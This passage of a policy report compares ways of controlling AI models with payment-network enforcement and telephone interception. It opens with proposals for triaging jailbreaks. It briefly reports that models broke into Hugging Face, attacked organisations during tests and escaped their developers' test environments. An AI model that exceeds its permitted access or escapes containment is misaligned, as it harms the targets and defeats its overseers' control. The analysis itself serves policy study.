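CNAS proposed its own system on 26 June, before Anthropic's draft. CAISI and the NSA would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and assess the risk, so the developer would not be judging its own product. The criteria overlap with Anthropic's but add "depth", meaning whether the jailbreak works for one exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task by an agent. Including depth would have better described the UK institute's progress with Fable 5.

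Neither proposal includes a clear rule for when to withdraw a model. CNAS lists responses ranging from patching the jailbreak to checking users' identities to ending public access, and recommends stronger action for higher risks. Anthropic promised to start deploying fixes immediately for the worst jailbreaks, such as one attackers were using to devastate power grids or banks. The June argument was over whether a fix was enough or Anthropic had to withdraw the model while it worked on one.

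### The European powers

The EU has a clearer legal basis for the same kind of action. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT. Under *Article 93*, it can ask a provider to comply with its obligations, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can ask for measures against a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about harm at EU level. On a plain reading, a request to withdraw a model, the broadest measure, has no such condition and need only be "necessary and appropriate".

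In practice, the Commission intends to start with compliance dialogues and use its other tools only if those fail (European Commission, 2026). Its AI Office, which supervises these models, can hold a formal dialogue with a provider, and the Commission can make the provider's promises binding instead of issuing an order. The other tools include demands for information, access to a model for testing, and fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

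This process is fairer to companies than a 90-minute ultimatum, but much slower. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. The Commission sent both companies questions in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing their answers in early December, and that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Staffing may be one limit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate for its enforcement work.

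A European restriction would also be easier to apply than the American one, because a provider would have to exclude customers by location, which it can estimate from billing and network addresses. However, people in China get round such limits by buying access through resellers.

The July cases would be a poor test of the power to withdraw models from the European market. The Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing. The models also escaped from the companies' own test environments, so withdrawing them would not have prevented the attacks.

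## What do payment networks show?

Card companies and banks have long been able to see a payment, identify whose account it came from, refuse it, and drop the customer, and AI providers are now learning to use similar powers. Governments have relied on these powers in finance since 1970, and researchers have measured how well parts of the system work. When a software company targeted the bank accounts behind spam-advertised pirate software, it nearly ended the trade. Anti-money-laundering reporting is a much larger system that costs banks billions of dollars a year, but nobody can say with confidence what it prevents.

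### How a card payment works

A card payment involves five parties (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012, *Priceless*). The customer's card comes from an issuing bank, and the merchant has an account at an acquiring bank. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the two banks.

1. The customer types a card number into the merchant's website. The merchant sends it to the acquiring bank with the price.
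2. The acquiring bank passes the request through the network to the issuing bank, along with a code for the merchant's line of business (5912 for pharmacies).
3. The issuing bank checks the customer's funds and the risk of fraud, then approves or refuses, often in real time.
4. After an approval it sets the money aside, and about a day later it pays the acquiring bank.

Visa has no direct contract with most merchants. Its rules bind the banks that sign them up, called acquiring banks, and these banks are responsible for their merchants. If a customer disputes a charge months later and the merchant has vanished, the acquiring bank pays. Risky merchants therefore pay more for an account. A payment company that specialises in them might take 10% or more of each sale, compared with under 2% for an ordinary shop, and providers of such accounts commonly hold back a tenth of the takings for three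 to six months. Visa can fine an acquiring bank whose merchants break the rules and, as a last resort, stop it from signing up any merchants. In June 2011 Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk and allowed only banks with at least $100 million in equity capital to take on new merchants of that kind.

AI resale has no such chain of liability. If a provider bans a relay operator in Singapore, the operator doesn't forfeit months of revenue and can open another account within hours.

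### How the law enlists banks

The networks' rules are private contracts. The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its later amendments add duties set by law, which the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) administers. A bank has to verify each new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number. If the customer is a company, the bank also has to identify anyone who owns 25% or more of it, a stricter test than the 50% threshold in Anthropic's ownership rule. The bank has to report cash transactions above $10,000 a day and suspicious activity, usually from $5,000 up. About 335,000 institutions and other filers submit such reports, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

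Other countries have similar laws, largely because of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 set up in 1989. It writes the international standards, evaluates how well countries apply them and publishes lists of those that fall short. Banks elsewhere treat customers from a listed country with more suspicion, which gives that country's government a reason to change its laws.

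Banks work under two rules that have no counterpart in AI monitoring so far. First, a US bank may not tell customers that it has reported them, whereas Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards send the flag to the customer. Second, investigators can search across institutions. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN passed on 1,065 law enforcement requests about 6,883 suspects to 13,887 financial institutions, which reported 64,259 matches. More than 7,200 institutions have also registered to share suspicions with one another. An investigator who wants to know whether a suspect used Claude, ChatGPT or any of a dozen gateways has to ask each company separately.

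### Following spam to the bank

The best evidence that payment control works comes from the spam trade. In 2010 most spammers worked on commission, earning 30 to 50% of each sale they brought to an "affiliate programme", which ran the shops, took the payments and arranged delivery. Filters, blacklists and website takedowns had not stopped the business, so a group of computer scientists in California studied which part of it would be hardest to replace, and published the results in 2011.

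In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam, partly by running spam-sending software under their own control. They followed the links to shops selling medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software, and worked out which affiliate programme ran each shop. They then bought goods from the shops, and the bank that had issued their cards told them which acquiring bank had taken the money.

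One order shows how spread out the business was. A network of infected computers sent an email advertising Viagra. The link led to a shop with a Russian domain name, a name server in China and a web server in Brazil, and the checkout page ran on a machine in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan took the payment. The pills arrived from Chennai ten days later.

The researchers got bank details for 76 purchases, and only 13 acquiring banks had handled them. When they weighted the shops by the amount of spam advertising them, three banks accounted for over 95% of the goods. They calculated that figure by assuming that all shops in a programme used the same bank, and found only two exceptions among their purchases.

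Domain registration was concentrated too, with a single Russian company registering almost 40% of the advertised domain names. But a spammer who lost a domain could buy another for under a dollar, and replacing a server was nearly as easy. Getting a new merchant account took days or weeks and involved set-up fees and background checks, and few banks would knowingly accept the business. The researchers kept placing orders for four months after the main study. Many programmes had changed banks, but most had moved to another bank already on the list. Only one new bank appeared, and three big drug programmes had moved to it.

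Replacement time matters for AI too. An API account is much closer to a domain name than to a merchant account.

### Closing the accounts

Levchenko and colleagues had only proposed targeting the banks. Companies whose products the spammers were counterfeiting soon began doing so, and McCoy's group, which overlapped with the earlier one, measured the results. Between 2010 and 2012 the group tried to place 676 orders with 25 drug programmes and 15 software programmes, and 429 went through, using 30 banks.

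Brand owners bought counterfeits through the websites and gave the evidence to the card network, which traced the acquiring bank and told it to deal with the merchant or face fines. McCoy and colleagues obtained the dates of about 170 such complaints. The targeted merchant account nearly always disappeared within 30 days.

They then checked what happened on their next order from each programme that had stopped using an account. The percentages below come from their counts.

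| Accounts that went out of use | Next order went through the same bank | Next order went through a different bank | No further order succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, no complaint (141) | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Drugs, after a complaint (32) | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| Software, no complaint (44) | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Software, after a complaint (16) | 13% | 50% | 38% |

Complaints mostly displaced the drug sellers. They lost their bank, but were no more likely to stop selling than programmes whose accounts had lapsed for other reasons. The pirated-software programmes stopped about twice as often after a complaint. But with 16 accounts, that difference reflects a few cases, and the complaints were not assigned at random.

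The sellers' own reactions are better evidence that the software campaign worked. In November 2011 one programme told its affiliates that it was closing while it looked for a new bank. A user of a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", using the trade's name for pirated software. McCoy and colleagues attribute the campaign's success to the persistence of one large software company, which complained about every programme and then pursued each new account, so a bank that took on any of them could expect trouble. Nobody did the same to the drug sellers, who had more money and more banks to turn to. Even so, a programme forced to change banks lost time and often the money its old bank was holding back, which could exceed $1 million. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that cutting off payments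 also limited services that knock websites offline for a fee.

The surviving sellers adapted in several ways. Two software programmes stopped selling the complaining company's products but went on pirating everyone else's. They kept their accounts because only a brand's owner could complain about it. Drug programmes began replacing the name Viagra with the generic name, sildenafil citrate. Others lied about their line of business. In 2010 close to 90% of the drug orders carried a correct pharmacy code, but by the last two months of the study nearly 70% carried a false one, such as cosmetics or groceries. One software seller ran its payments through a car rental agency in Spain.

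Some sellers introduced identity checks to keep out investigators making test purchases. They phoned new customers or asked for a scan of a driving licence, a bank card or a prescription. Real customers hated the checks. One affiliate reported that only about 10% of orders were going through, and another that new customers cancelled when they heard about the photo ID. These are forum complaints from people who had lost commissions, but they suggest why a business would check identity only when it has to.

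### Twenty-six million reports

The spam campaign needed a few hundred test purchases, whereas anti-money-laundering law relies on a large volume of reports. In fiscal 2025 US institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports. The chairman of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) and one of its subcommittee chairmen complained in a June letter to FinCEN that most of these reports go unused. They cited a finding by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), that law enforcement accessed only 5.4% of cash reports, and wrote that 4% of suspicious activity reports lead to follow-up inquiries.

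The 4% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey of 19 large banks by their own lobby group, the Bank Policy Institute. It is the 2017 median among banks that recorded such inquiries, but the letter presents it alongside the volume for 2025. It also measures how often investigators came back to the bank, which they don't need to do to read a report in FinCEN's database.

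The 19 banks in the same survey reviewed about 16 million automated alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. If the median bank is typical, one report in 25 then drew an inquiry, or roughly one alert in 625. Most alerts about rare misuse are also false in AI monitoring, and banks have had decades to improve their alerts.

FinCEN's own figures are much more favorable. Agencies searched the reports 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025, and criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) searched them in 94% of their cases. The FBI arrested 5,957 people "tied to" the reports, a phrase that covers even a suspect whose bank once filed a cash report that no agent needed. By a narrower measure, 11.7% of the cases that the IRS investigators opened began with a report. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the current law, puts that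 at 275 investigations. GAO concluded that the government still needed a consistent way to track the results of its efforts against illicit finance.

Banks file so many reports because they face penalties for missing a suspicious transaction and none for reporting an innocent one. Court (2026) told Congress in *Testimony of John Court* that a bank has to file if it can't identify a lawful purpose for a transaction. Examiners who judge a bank's compliance aren't allowed to know how investigators used its reports. By Court's account, examiners criticised one bank's paperwork on work that law enforcement had praised. Court is general counsel of the Bank Policy Institute and speaks for banks that want lighter rules, but the incentive to over-report is real. FinCEN's penalties for the year came to over $1.3 billion, nearly all of it from TD Bank.

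Inflation made things worse, because the $10,000 threshold for cash reports has not changed in more than fifty years. That sum was worth roughly $80,000 in today's money when the threshold was set. A rule that once caught unusual transactions now covers a busy restaurant's weekly takings. Keeping deposits below the limit can also prompt a suspicious activity report. In October 2025 FinCEN clarified that being near the limit isn't suspicious in itself and that banks needn't document each decision not to report.

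Compliance costs are large but hard to estimate. The House letter puts them at $59 billion a year, citing a study commissioned by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software. The 19 banks in the 2018 survey reported spending $2.4 billion and employing over 14,000 people. FinCEN estimates that each report takes 1.98 hours, while Bank Policy Institute's *BPI Survey Finds FinCEN Significantly Underestimates SAR Filing Demands* (2024) puts it at 21.41. For 4.8 million reports, that is fewer than 5,000 full-time staff nationwide at the lower estimate and about 50,000 at the higher one. GAO found that at 11 institutions, identity checks made up 29% of compliance costs and reporting 28%, according to RegReport's *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds* (2020).

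However, governments recover very little criminal money. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities probably seize around 0.2% of the proceeds laundered through the financial system. In November 2025 FATF rated more than 80% of jurisdictions as having low or moderate effectiveness at recovering criminal assets. Seizures don't measure deterrence, and drug gangs do have to pay professional launderers, but nobody knows how much crime that expense prevents.

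Banks are better at stopping criminal money when someone tells them which payment is criminal. FinCEN's programme for victims of online fraud asks foreign authorities to freeze stolen money before it moves on. Of the $362.6 million reported in fiscal 2025, its partners froze $182.2 million, and $95.5 million went back to victims.

### Cryptocurrency and other ways round

Some of the counterfeiters McCoy studied tried accepting Bitcoin in 2012, without success. Their customers had clicked on an advertisement, and few would learn how a cryptocurrency worked to save money on software. Over 95% of one large online pharmacy's revenue had come through card networks.

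WikiLeaks had more committed supporters. In late November 2010 it began publishing secret US diplomatic cables, and within three weeks PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and Bank of America had stopped handling its donations without a court order. WikiLeaks later said the blockade had destroyed 95% of its revenue. In June 2011 it began accepting bitcoin, although Bitcoin's anonymous creator had publicly asked it not to, fearing that the attention would kill a young project. Donations kept coming and the coins later rose enormously in value, so the blockade drew attention to a payment system that no company could shut down. In 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court ordered the card company Valitor to resume processing the donations. Valitor had also handled four of McCoy and colleagues' drug orders.

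Russia had time to prepare for losing access to foreign payment networks. In 2014, after the annexation of Crimea, US sanctions led Visa and Mastercard to cut off several Russian banks. Russia then built its own centre for processing card payments, a national card called Mir, and a substitute for SWIFT, the messaging system that banks around the world use to send each other payment instructions. In March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, the EU required SWIFT to exclude seven Russian banks, and Visa and Mastercard left the country. Cards that Russian banks had already issued kept working in Russian shops because the payments no longer passed through the two networks.

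Russia's substitutes worked much less well abroad. Several Turkish banks stopped accepting Mir cards in September 2022 after the US Treasury warned that they might face sanctions. Trade with China moved largely into yuan and roubles, but many Chinese banks delayed or refused Russian payments after the US threatened them with sanctions in December 2023. Still, the limited cut-off of 2014 was a warning that gave Russia eight years to prepare for a larger one. Foreign customers of American AI companies got a similar warning in June 2026.

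Stablecoins made evasion easier. They are cryptocurrency tokens that the issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar, which makes them more practical for trade than bitcoin. But the issuer can also freeze them. Garantex, a Moscow cryptocurrency exchange, kept operating for almost three years after the US sanctioned it in April 2022. In March 2025 American, German and Finnish authorities seized its servers and domain names, and Tether, the largest stablecoin issuer, froze about $28 million in tokens. Garantex's customers soon moved to a new exchange, Grinex, which relied on A7A5, a rouble stablecoin issued in Kyrgyzstan and backed by a sanctioned Russian bank. Tether could not freeze A7A5, and users moved tens of billions of dollars' worth of it before the US sanctioned the network that August and the EU did so in October. Users who wanted dollars still had to swap A7A5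 for something accepted outside the network, usually Tether's coin.

### Tornado Cash

Governments could sanction the operators of Mir and A7A5, but Bitcoin and Tornado Cash had no operator to sanction. Tornado Cash is a program that its own developers could not switch off, which makes it the closest financial parallel to a published AI model.

Payments on the Ethereum blockchain are public, so anyone can follow money from one address to another. Tornado Cash hides this trail. A user deposits a fixed sum, such as 10 ether, into a shared pool and keeps a secret code. Later, the user uses a new address to withdraw the same sum, submitting a mathematical proof that they know the code for one of the deposits without revealing which one. The pool is a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that runs whenever someone sends it a valid request. In May 2020 the developers gave up their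 ability to change the main contracts, so they could no longer alter the pools, shut them down or refuse a user.

The Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The department said people had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. The project's website quickly went offline, the code-hosting site GitHub removed its pages, and firms that relay requests to the blockchain began blocking those sent to Tornado Cash. Use fell sharply, but the contracts still accepted deposits from anyone who could reach them by other means, and North Korean hackers were using them again in 2024.

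In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. Sanctions law lets the Treasury block property, and the court held that an unchangeable smart contract isn't property, because nobody can own it or keep others from using it. The court left any change in the law to Congress. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

Governments had more success against the people who wrote the code. A Dutch court convicted one developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in 2024. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges. The convictions may deter other developers, but they did not affect the contracts. Similarly, prosecuting a company for publishing a dangerous model might deter others, but it would not affect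 the model already published.

Sanctions could still weaken Tornado Cash without stopping it because its users hide among the other people in the pool, so every honest user who leaves makes the service less useful to criminals. A downloaded model works equally well however many people use it. Thieves also have to convert stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money at some point, usually at an exchange that checks identities. A model's output needs no such conversion, although someone who asks a model how to make a pathogen still needs materials, which companies sell.

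### Pressure on lawful businesses

The power to refuse payments has repeatedly affected people who had broken no law, as in the cases of WikiLeaks and Operation Choke Point. Under Choke Point, the US Justice Department began sending subpoenas in 2013 to banks and payment processors it suspected of serving fraudulent merchants. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, had published a list of merchant types it associated with high risk. The list included pyramid schemes, but also payday lenders and sellers of guns, tobacco and pornography, most of which are legal. Critics in Congress said banks were dropping lawful customers to avoid an investigation. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014, and the Justice Department ended the operation in 2017.

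This did not require a ban. If a customer brings in a few hundred dollars a year in fees but might trigger an inquiry that costs thousands, the bank is better off closing the account. Court describes the same calculation in 2026, with banks labelling ordinary customers "high risk" and then finding them too expensive to keep.

In July 2025 the pressure came from Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, which asked payment companies to stop serving online game stores that sold games depicting rape and incest. Within days Steam, the largest PC game store, banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors and card networks, and removed hundreds of titles. Itch.io, a smaller store that many independent developers use, hid all its adult games from search, including many unrelated to the complaint, while it reviewed them.

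Mastercard then said that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that Mastercard had communicated through the payment processors and their banks, which had cited Mastercard's rule against transactions that could damage its brand. Both accounts may be accurate. Mastercard's broad rule became a ban on particular games as it passed through the banks and processors, and the developers had nobody to appeal to.

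An AI provider makes such decisions itself, so it can't blame a company above it. But its tools are as easy to redirect as a payment network's. A company that has trained a classifier to find questions about pathogens can train another to find questions about abortion or a banned political party. A government that can require the first classifier can try to require the others too.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

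Card networks make a good control point partly because there are few of them. Two networks cover nearly all Western customers of spam-advertised goods, so a brand owner had only two companies to persuade. Anti-money-laundering law has to work through hundreds of thousands of firms, and GAO found that examiners cited about 23% of the banks they supervised for violations each year from 2015 to 2018. The handful of developers behind leading AI models more closely resemble the card networks, but the resellers and gateways between them and the public more closely resemble the banks.

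Payment networks also show how much oversight depends on clear evidence of harm. A brand owner could prove a sale was counterfeit by buying the product, which cost a few tens of dollars. Banks watching for money laundering see only amounts, dates and names, and mostly have to guess. AI providers see far more, since users often state what they want in their prompts. That also makes the monitoring more intrusive, and Ansari notes that the law on watching individual requests lags well behind the technology. But a provider cannot make a test purchase from someone who is misusing a model in private. It could make one from a reseller, by buying access through a relay, sending a prompt it would recognise and seeing which account the prompt arrived under.

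Banks have had a legal duty to act for half a century, and they have complied by filing reports. The software campaign, by contrast, asked for a specific result, the closure of an account, and checked whether it happened. A law requiring AI providers to report suspicious prompts would probably produce millions of reports too, unless it also required someone to tell the providers which ones had been useful.

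The comparison with payment networks is weakest on substitutes, because a payment needs someone at the other end who will accept it. The pharmacy couldn't move to Bitcoin unless its customers did, and Russians couldn't pay with Mir in Istanbul once Turkish banks refused it. Payment control is strong mostly because these other parties have no reason to switch, whereas a user can leave Claude for a downloaded model without anyone else switching.

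Payments also leave time to intervene. Settlement takes about a day, the bank may hold part of a merchant's money for six months, and a victim who reports fraud quickly has some chance of getting the money back. A model's answer reaches the user within seconds, and the provider can't take it back.

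## What does telephone interception show?

Telephone companies are an older control point than card networks, and governments have used them mainly to listen to calls. In 1994 the US Congress made American phone companies build wiretapping into their networks, and many other countries have similar laws. The arrangement worked for about twenty years. Then people took up messaging apps whose operators can't read the messages, and by 2025 American police were encountering encryption in about a third of their wiretaps. Police have recovered part of what they lost by breaking into phones sold specially to criminals. Spies have also broken into the wiretapping equipment.

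### From a court order to a recording

A wiretap on a modern phone network has four stages:

1. The police apply to a judge. To hear calls in the United States, they need probable cause to believe that someone is committing a serious crime, and they have to explain why ordinary methods have failed or probably would. The order lasts up to 30 days, and judges can extend it.
2. The police take the order to the phone company, or carrier. An employee there enters the target's number into the switch, the computer that connects calls.
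3. Whenever the target makes or receives a call, the switch adds a silent extra party, roughly as in a conference call. It sends that copy to a police office while the conversation is still going on.
4. The police receive the words on one channel and the call data on another: who called whom, when, and through which cell tower. A different order, which is easier to get, covers only the call data.

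Industry standards set the format of these channels, so a police force can use the same equipment to connect to any carrier. The European standard, which many countries outside Europe also use, adds a third channel for administrative messages such as the order to start or stop a tap.

Wiretaps are rare and expensive. American judges authorised 1,735 of them in 2025, at an average cost of $92,963, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. A carrier intercepts calls only after receiving an order against a particular target, whereas an AI provider's classifiers scan everybody's requests.

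### What the 1994 law covers

Police used to tap a phone by attaching wires to the line. In the early 1990s digital switches and features such as call forwarding made that harder, and the FBI pressed Congress for what became the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). Under CALEA, a carrier must be able to isolate one subscriber's calls and deliver them, with the call data, to a place outside its premises without the subscriber noticing. A carrier employee must switch on each tap made inside the carrier's switching centres. Congress authorised $500 million to help carriers adapt older equipment.

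Congress also excluded "information services", which include email and other electronic messaging, from CALEA. A carrier has to decrypt a customer's communications only if it supplied the encryption and holds the key. The government can't dictate how a carrier designs its network, or forbid it to adopt new products because they are hard to tap.

In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, extended CALEA to broadband companies and to internet telephone services that connect with ordinary phone numbers, giving them until May 2007 to comply. Universities and libraries sued and lost. The extension covered internet connections but not most of the apps that run over them. A broadband company can copy all the data going to and from a suspect's house, but if the suspect uses an encrypted app, the police can't read the copy.

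### Messages the carrier can't read

With end-to-end encryption, the app on the sender's phone scrambles each message so that only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. The company that runs the app delivers the messages but has no key to read them. Apple built this into iMessage in 2011, and WhatsApp finished switching it on for more than a billion people in April 2016, without users having to do anything. The European Commission now estimates that around 70% of popular chat platforms use end-to-end encryption.

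The US wiretap statistics changed greatly within ten years. The 2015 figures below come from The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016), and the 2024 encryption figures come from the U.S. Courts' report for that year.

| | 2015 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretaps authorised | 4,148 | about 2,280 | 1,735 |
| State wiretaps that met encryption | 7 | 258 | 229 |
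| Federal wiretaps that met encryption | 6 | 350 | 296 |
| Police could not read the messages | at least 4 | 533 | 486 |

The Intercept's headline was fair in 2016, when encryption was encountered in 0.3% of wiretaps. By 2025 the share had risen to 30%. The real share is probably higher, because prosecutors submitted no data on 329 of that year's wiretaps, and excluding those gives 37%. Police failed to read the messages in 93% of the cases where they encountered encryption that year.

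Even this probably understates the loss, since an investigator who knows that a suspect uses only Signal has little reason to spend $93,000 on a tap. Taps that were never requested may explain part of the fall in the total, which dropped 58% in ten years. Almost all of that fall was in applications that listed narcotics as the most serious offence, which went from 3,292 to 887, while all others went from 856 to 848. Drug dealers giving up phone calls would explain this, but so might a change in how prosecutors label cases, because the courts list some drug-related offences under other headings. The drop in 2025 also had its own causes. The Drug Enforcement Administration had cleared a backlog the year before, and investigators at Homeland Security blamed government shutdowns, new priorities and staff losses.

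A wiretap can still be useful when police encounter encryption, because they may get ordinary calls, text messages and call data. Wiretaps led to 5,633 arrests in 2025, 3% more than in 2024, although there were 24% fewer taps.

### How much have the police lost?

The European Commission says encryption "increasingly prevents" police from reaching critical evidence. An expert group set up by the EU called encryption "the biggest technical challenge" for investigators, according to TechRadar's *The EU wants to decrypt your private data by 2030*.

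Law enforcement agencies have rarely been able to say how much access they have lost to encryption. The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015) quotes Amy Hess, then a senior FBI official, admitting that "we've done a really bad job collecting empirical data". The FBI later told Congress that it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones in a single year, then conceded in 2018 that it had counted many of them more than once. The true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

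The usual reply is that police have gained far more than they lost. The law professor Peter Swire argued in 2011 that investigators were living in a "golden age for surveillance", because phones record where people go and whom they contact. Companies hold much of the other evidence, and police can get it with a warrant. Police can also search the phone itself, where the messages are readable. By 2020 more than 2,000 American police agencies had bought tools for extracting a phone's contents. *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026), written for the European Parliament, summarises a similar argument from European Digital Rights, an umbrella group of campaigners, that police already have ample data and there isn't enough evidence that forcing companies to keep more would improve results.

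This reply also has gaps. Europol and Eurojust, the EU's police and judicial agencies, complain that companies routinely delete traffic data before a request arrives. And none of these sources fully replaces a live wiretap. The police have more evidence than they had in 1994, but less of the kind that lets them step in early. Location records and a seized phone are good for proving a crime that has already happened, while a conversation can reveal one that people are still planning.

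### Phones made for criminals

Some of the most cautious criminals paid for special phones instead of using WhatsApp or Signal. This gave the police a few small companies to attack.

EncroChat sold handsets that users could wipe in an emergency. They cost about €1,000 each, plus €1,500 for six months' service. French police found the company's servers in France and, in spring 2020, used them to send the handsets software that copied users' messages. French and Dutch police read the messages for more than two months, until EncroChat noticed in June and told its customers to throw their phones away. EncroChat had only about 60,000 users, but by 2023 the operation had led to 6,558 arrests worldwide, and police had seized or frozen nearly €900 million.

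According to Europol, many of them moved to a rival, Sky ECC, which had about 170,000 users. Belgian, French and Dutch police got into that network as well, and by February 2021 were following the messages of about 70,000 people. They made mass arrests in March.

The Sky ECC arrests pushed customers towards ANOM, an encrypted phone service that the FBI was secretly running, and its active users rose from about 3,000 to 9,000. After American prosecutors shut down an earlier supplier in 2018, a developer who was building a new encrypted phone had offered it to the FBI in the hope of a lighter sentence. The ANOM app attached a hidden key to each message so that police could decrypt a copy. Criminals vouched for the phones and sold them to each other. By the time the FBI and its partners ended the operation in June 2021, they had collected 27 million messages and made more than 800 arrests.

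Criminals probably paid thousands of euros for encrypted phones that were worse than a free app because other criminals recommended them and the seller promised anonymity, remote wiping and customer support. To provide those services, the seller needed servers and the ability to update every phone. Police used both to get in, because encryption did not protect users from whoever controlled the software.

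The method gets weaker with use. Europol said in 2024 that criminals had moved to smaller and more varied tools after the takedowns. Each takedown since then has tended to reach fewer users.

### Spies on the line

In 2004 and 2005 somebody tapped the mobile phones of about a hundred people in Greece, including the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, several ministers and the mayor of Athens. Their carrier, Vodafone Greece, used switches made by the Swedish company Ericsson. A routine software update had added Ericsson's wiretapping functions to the switches, but Vodafone had not bought the part that lets staff place taps and logs them. The intruders wrote their own program to switch the functions on and sent copies of the calls to a set of prepaid phones.

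Because the official system wasn't installed, no log showed the extra taps. The program also hid itself from the engineers. It was discovered only because a January 2005 update to it interfered with text messages and customers complained. Vodafone then had the program removed, which may have warned the intruders and made them harder to trace. No court has established who they were.

The American case was much bigger. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers linked to China, known as Salt Typhoon, had been inside several US carriers, perhaps for months, and had reached systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. The FBI confirmed in November that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied information about court-ordered surveillance, from which a foreign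 intelligence service could learn which of its agents the FBI is watching. The White House later counted nine affected companies.

Salt Typhoon got in partly through ordinary flaws in network equipment, so carriers would have been vulnerable even without CALEA. But because of CALEA, there was a wiretapping system for the hackers to find once they were inside. In December 2024 the US government's cybersecurity agency advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, which the FBI had complained about for a decade.

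Carriers' duty to secure interception equipment has proved weaker than their duty to build it. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA required carriers to protect their networks against unlawful access. It withdrew the ruling that November, under new leadership.

### Three attempts to extend the duty

Governments are now trying to apply something like CALEA to the companies whose services replaced phone calls. None of the three main efforts has settled the question of encryption.

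**The United Kingdom** sought access to stored data. Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys to a user's iCloud files on the user's own devices, so Apple can't open the files even with a warrant. The government sent Apple a secret "technical capability notice" requiring it to keep the ability to open them. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering the feature to new British users, according to Six Colors' *Finally, Apple can reveal the UK backdoor demand* (2026). Apple had no way to weaken the protection only for suspects, much as Anthropic had no way to block only foreigners in June 2026.

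American politicians objected, and Britain narrowed its demand to UK users. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*, that Apple is challenging that version too. On 19 November the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears such cases, publicly confirmed that the notice exists. Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the judges haven't decided whether it is lawful. A hearing is due in the first half of 2027. A government spokesperson compared the power to a judge's authority to open a suspect's home or parcel. Unlike a warrant to search one home, though, the demand would also weaken security for people who aren't suspects.

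EncroChat's customers switched services within months of learning that police had access to theirs, though many chose another phone for criminals. In 2018, technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had argued that criminals wouldn't simply switch in that situation.

**The European Union** is still preparing its plans. In 2014, its highest court struck down a law requiring companies to keep call and location data because it covered everyone indiscriminately. Since then, each country has made its own rules or none. The Commission meant to finish studying a replacement in early 2026 but hadn't published the results by July, and González Vidal and Mildebrath thought a proposal had become less certain because at least one influential member state had reservations. The Commission also promised a "technology roadmap" in 2026 to identify ways for police to read encrypted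 data without harming security. EFF, an American digital rights group that signed a joint letter against the plan, says there is no such way. The EU has also extended until 2028 a temporary rule that lets messaging companies voluntarily scan for child abuse material. The European Parliament wanted end-to-end encrypted chats left out, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament excludes end-to-end chats from message-scanning regime* (2026).

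**Canada** is closest to passing a law. The House of Commons approved Bill C-22, the Lawful Access Act, on 18 June 2026, after a clause-by-clause committee review limited to 30 minutes (Parliament Audit, *In a Single Day, the Lawful Access Bill Cleared Committee, Report Stage*, 2026). The Senate passed it on 3 December by 58 votes to 6, with amendments that the House still has to consider. The bill would let the government require "core providers" to build access for investigators and keep metadata. The version the House passed limits metadata retention to six months.

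The bill's decryption clause follows CALEA's, and one senator asked why Canada should demand less of Apple, Meta or Signal than the United States does. But the Canadian version would go further, because CALEA doesn't cover messaging services, as Geist (2026) points out in *I Obviously Believe It Can*. Geist, a law professor, is a prominent critic of the bill, but this point is correct. The bill does say that core providers need not create a "systemic vulnerability", and much will depend on how officials interpret that phrase.

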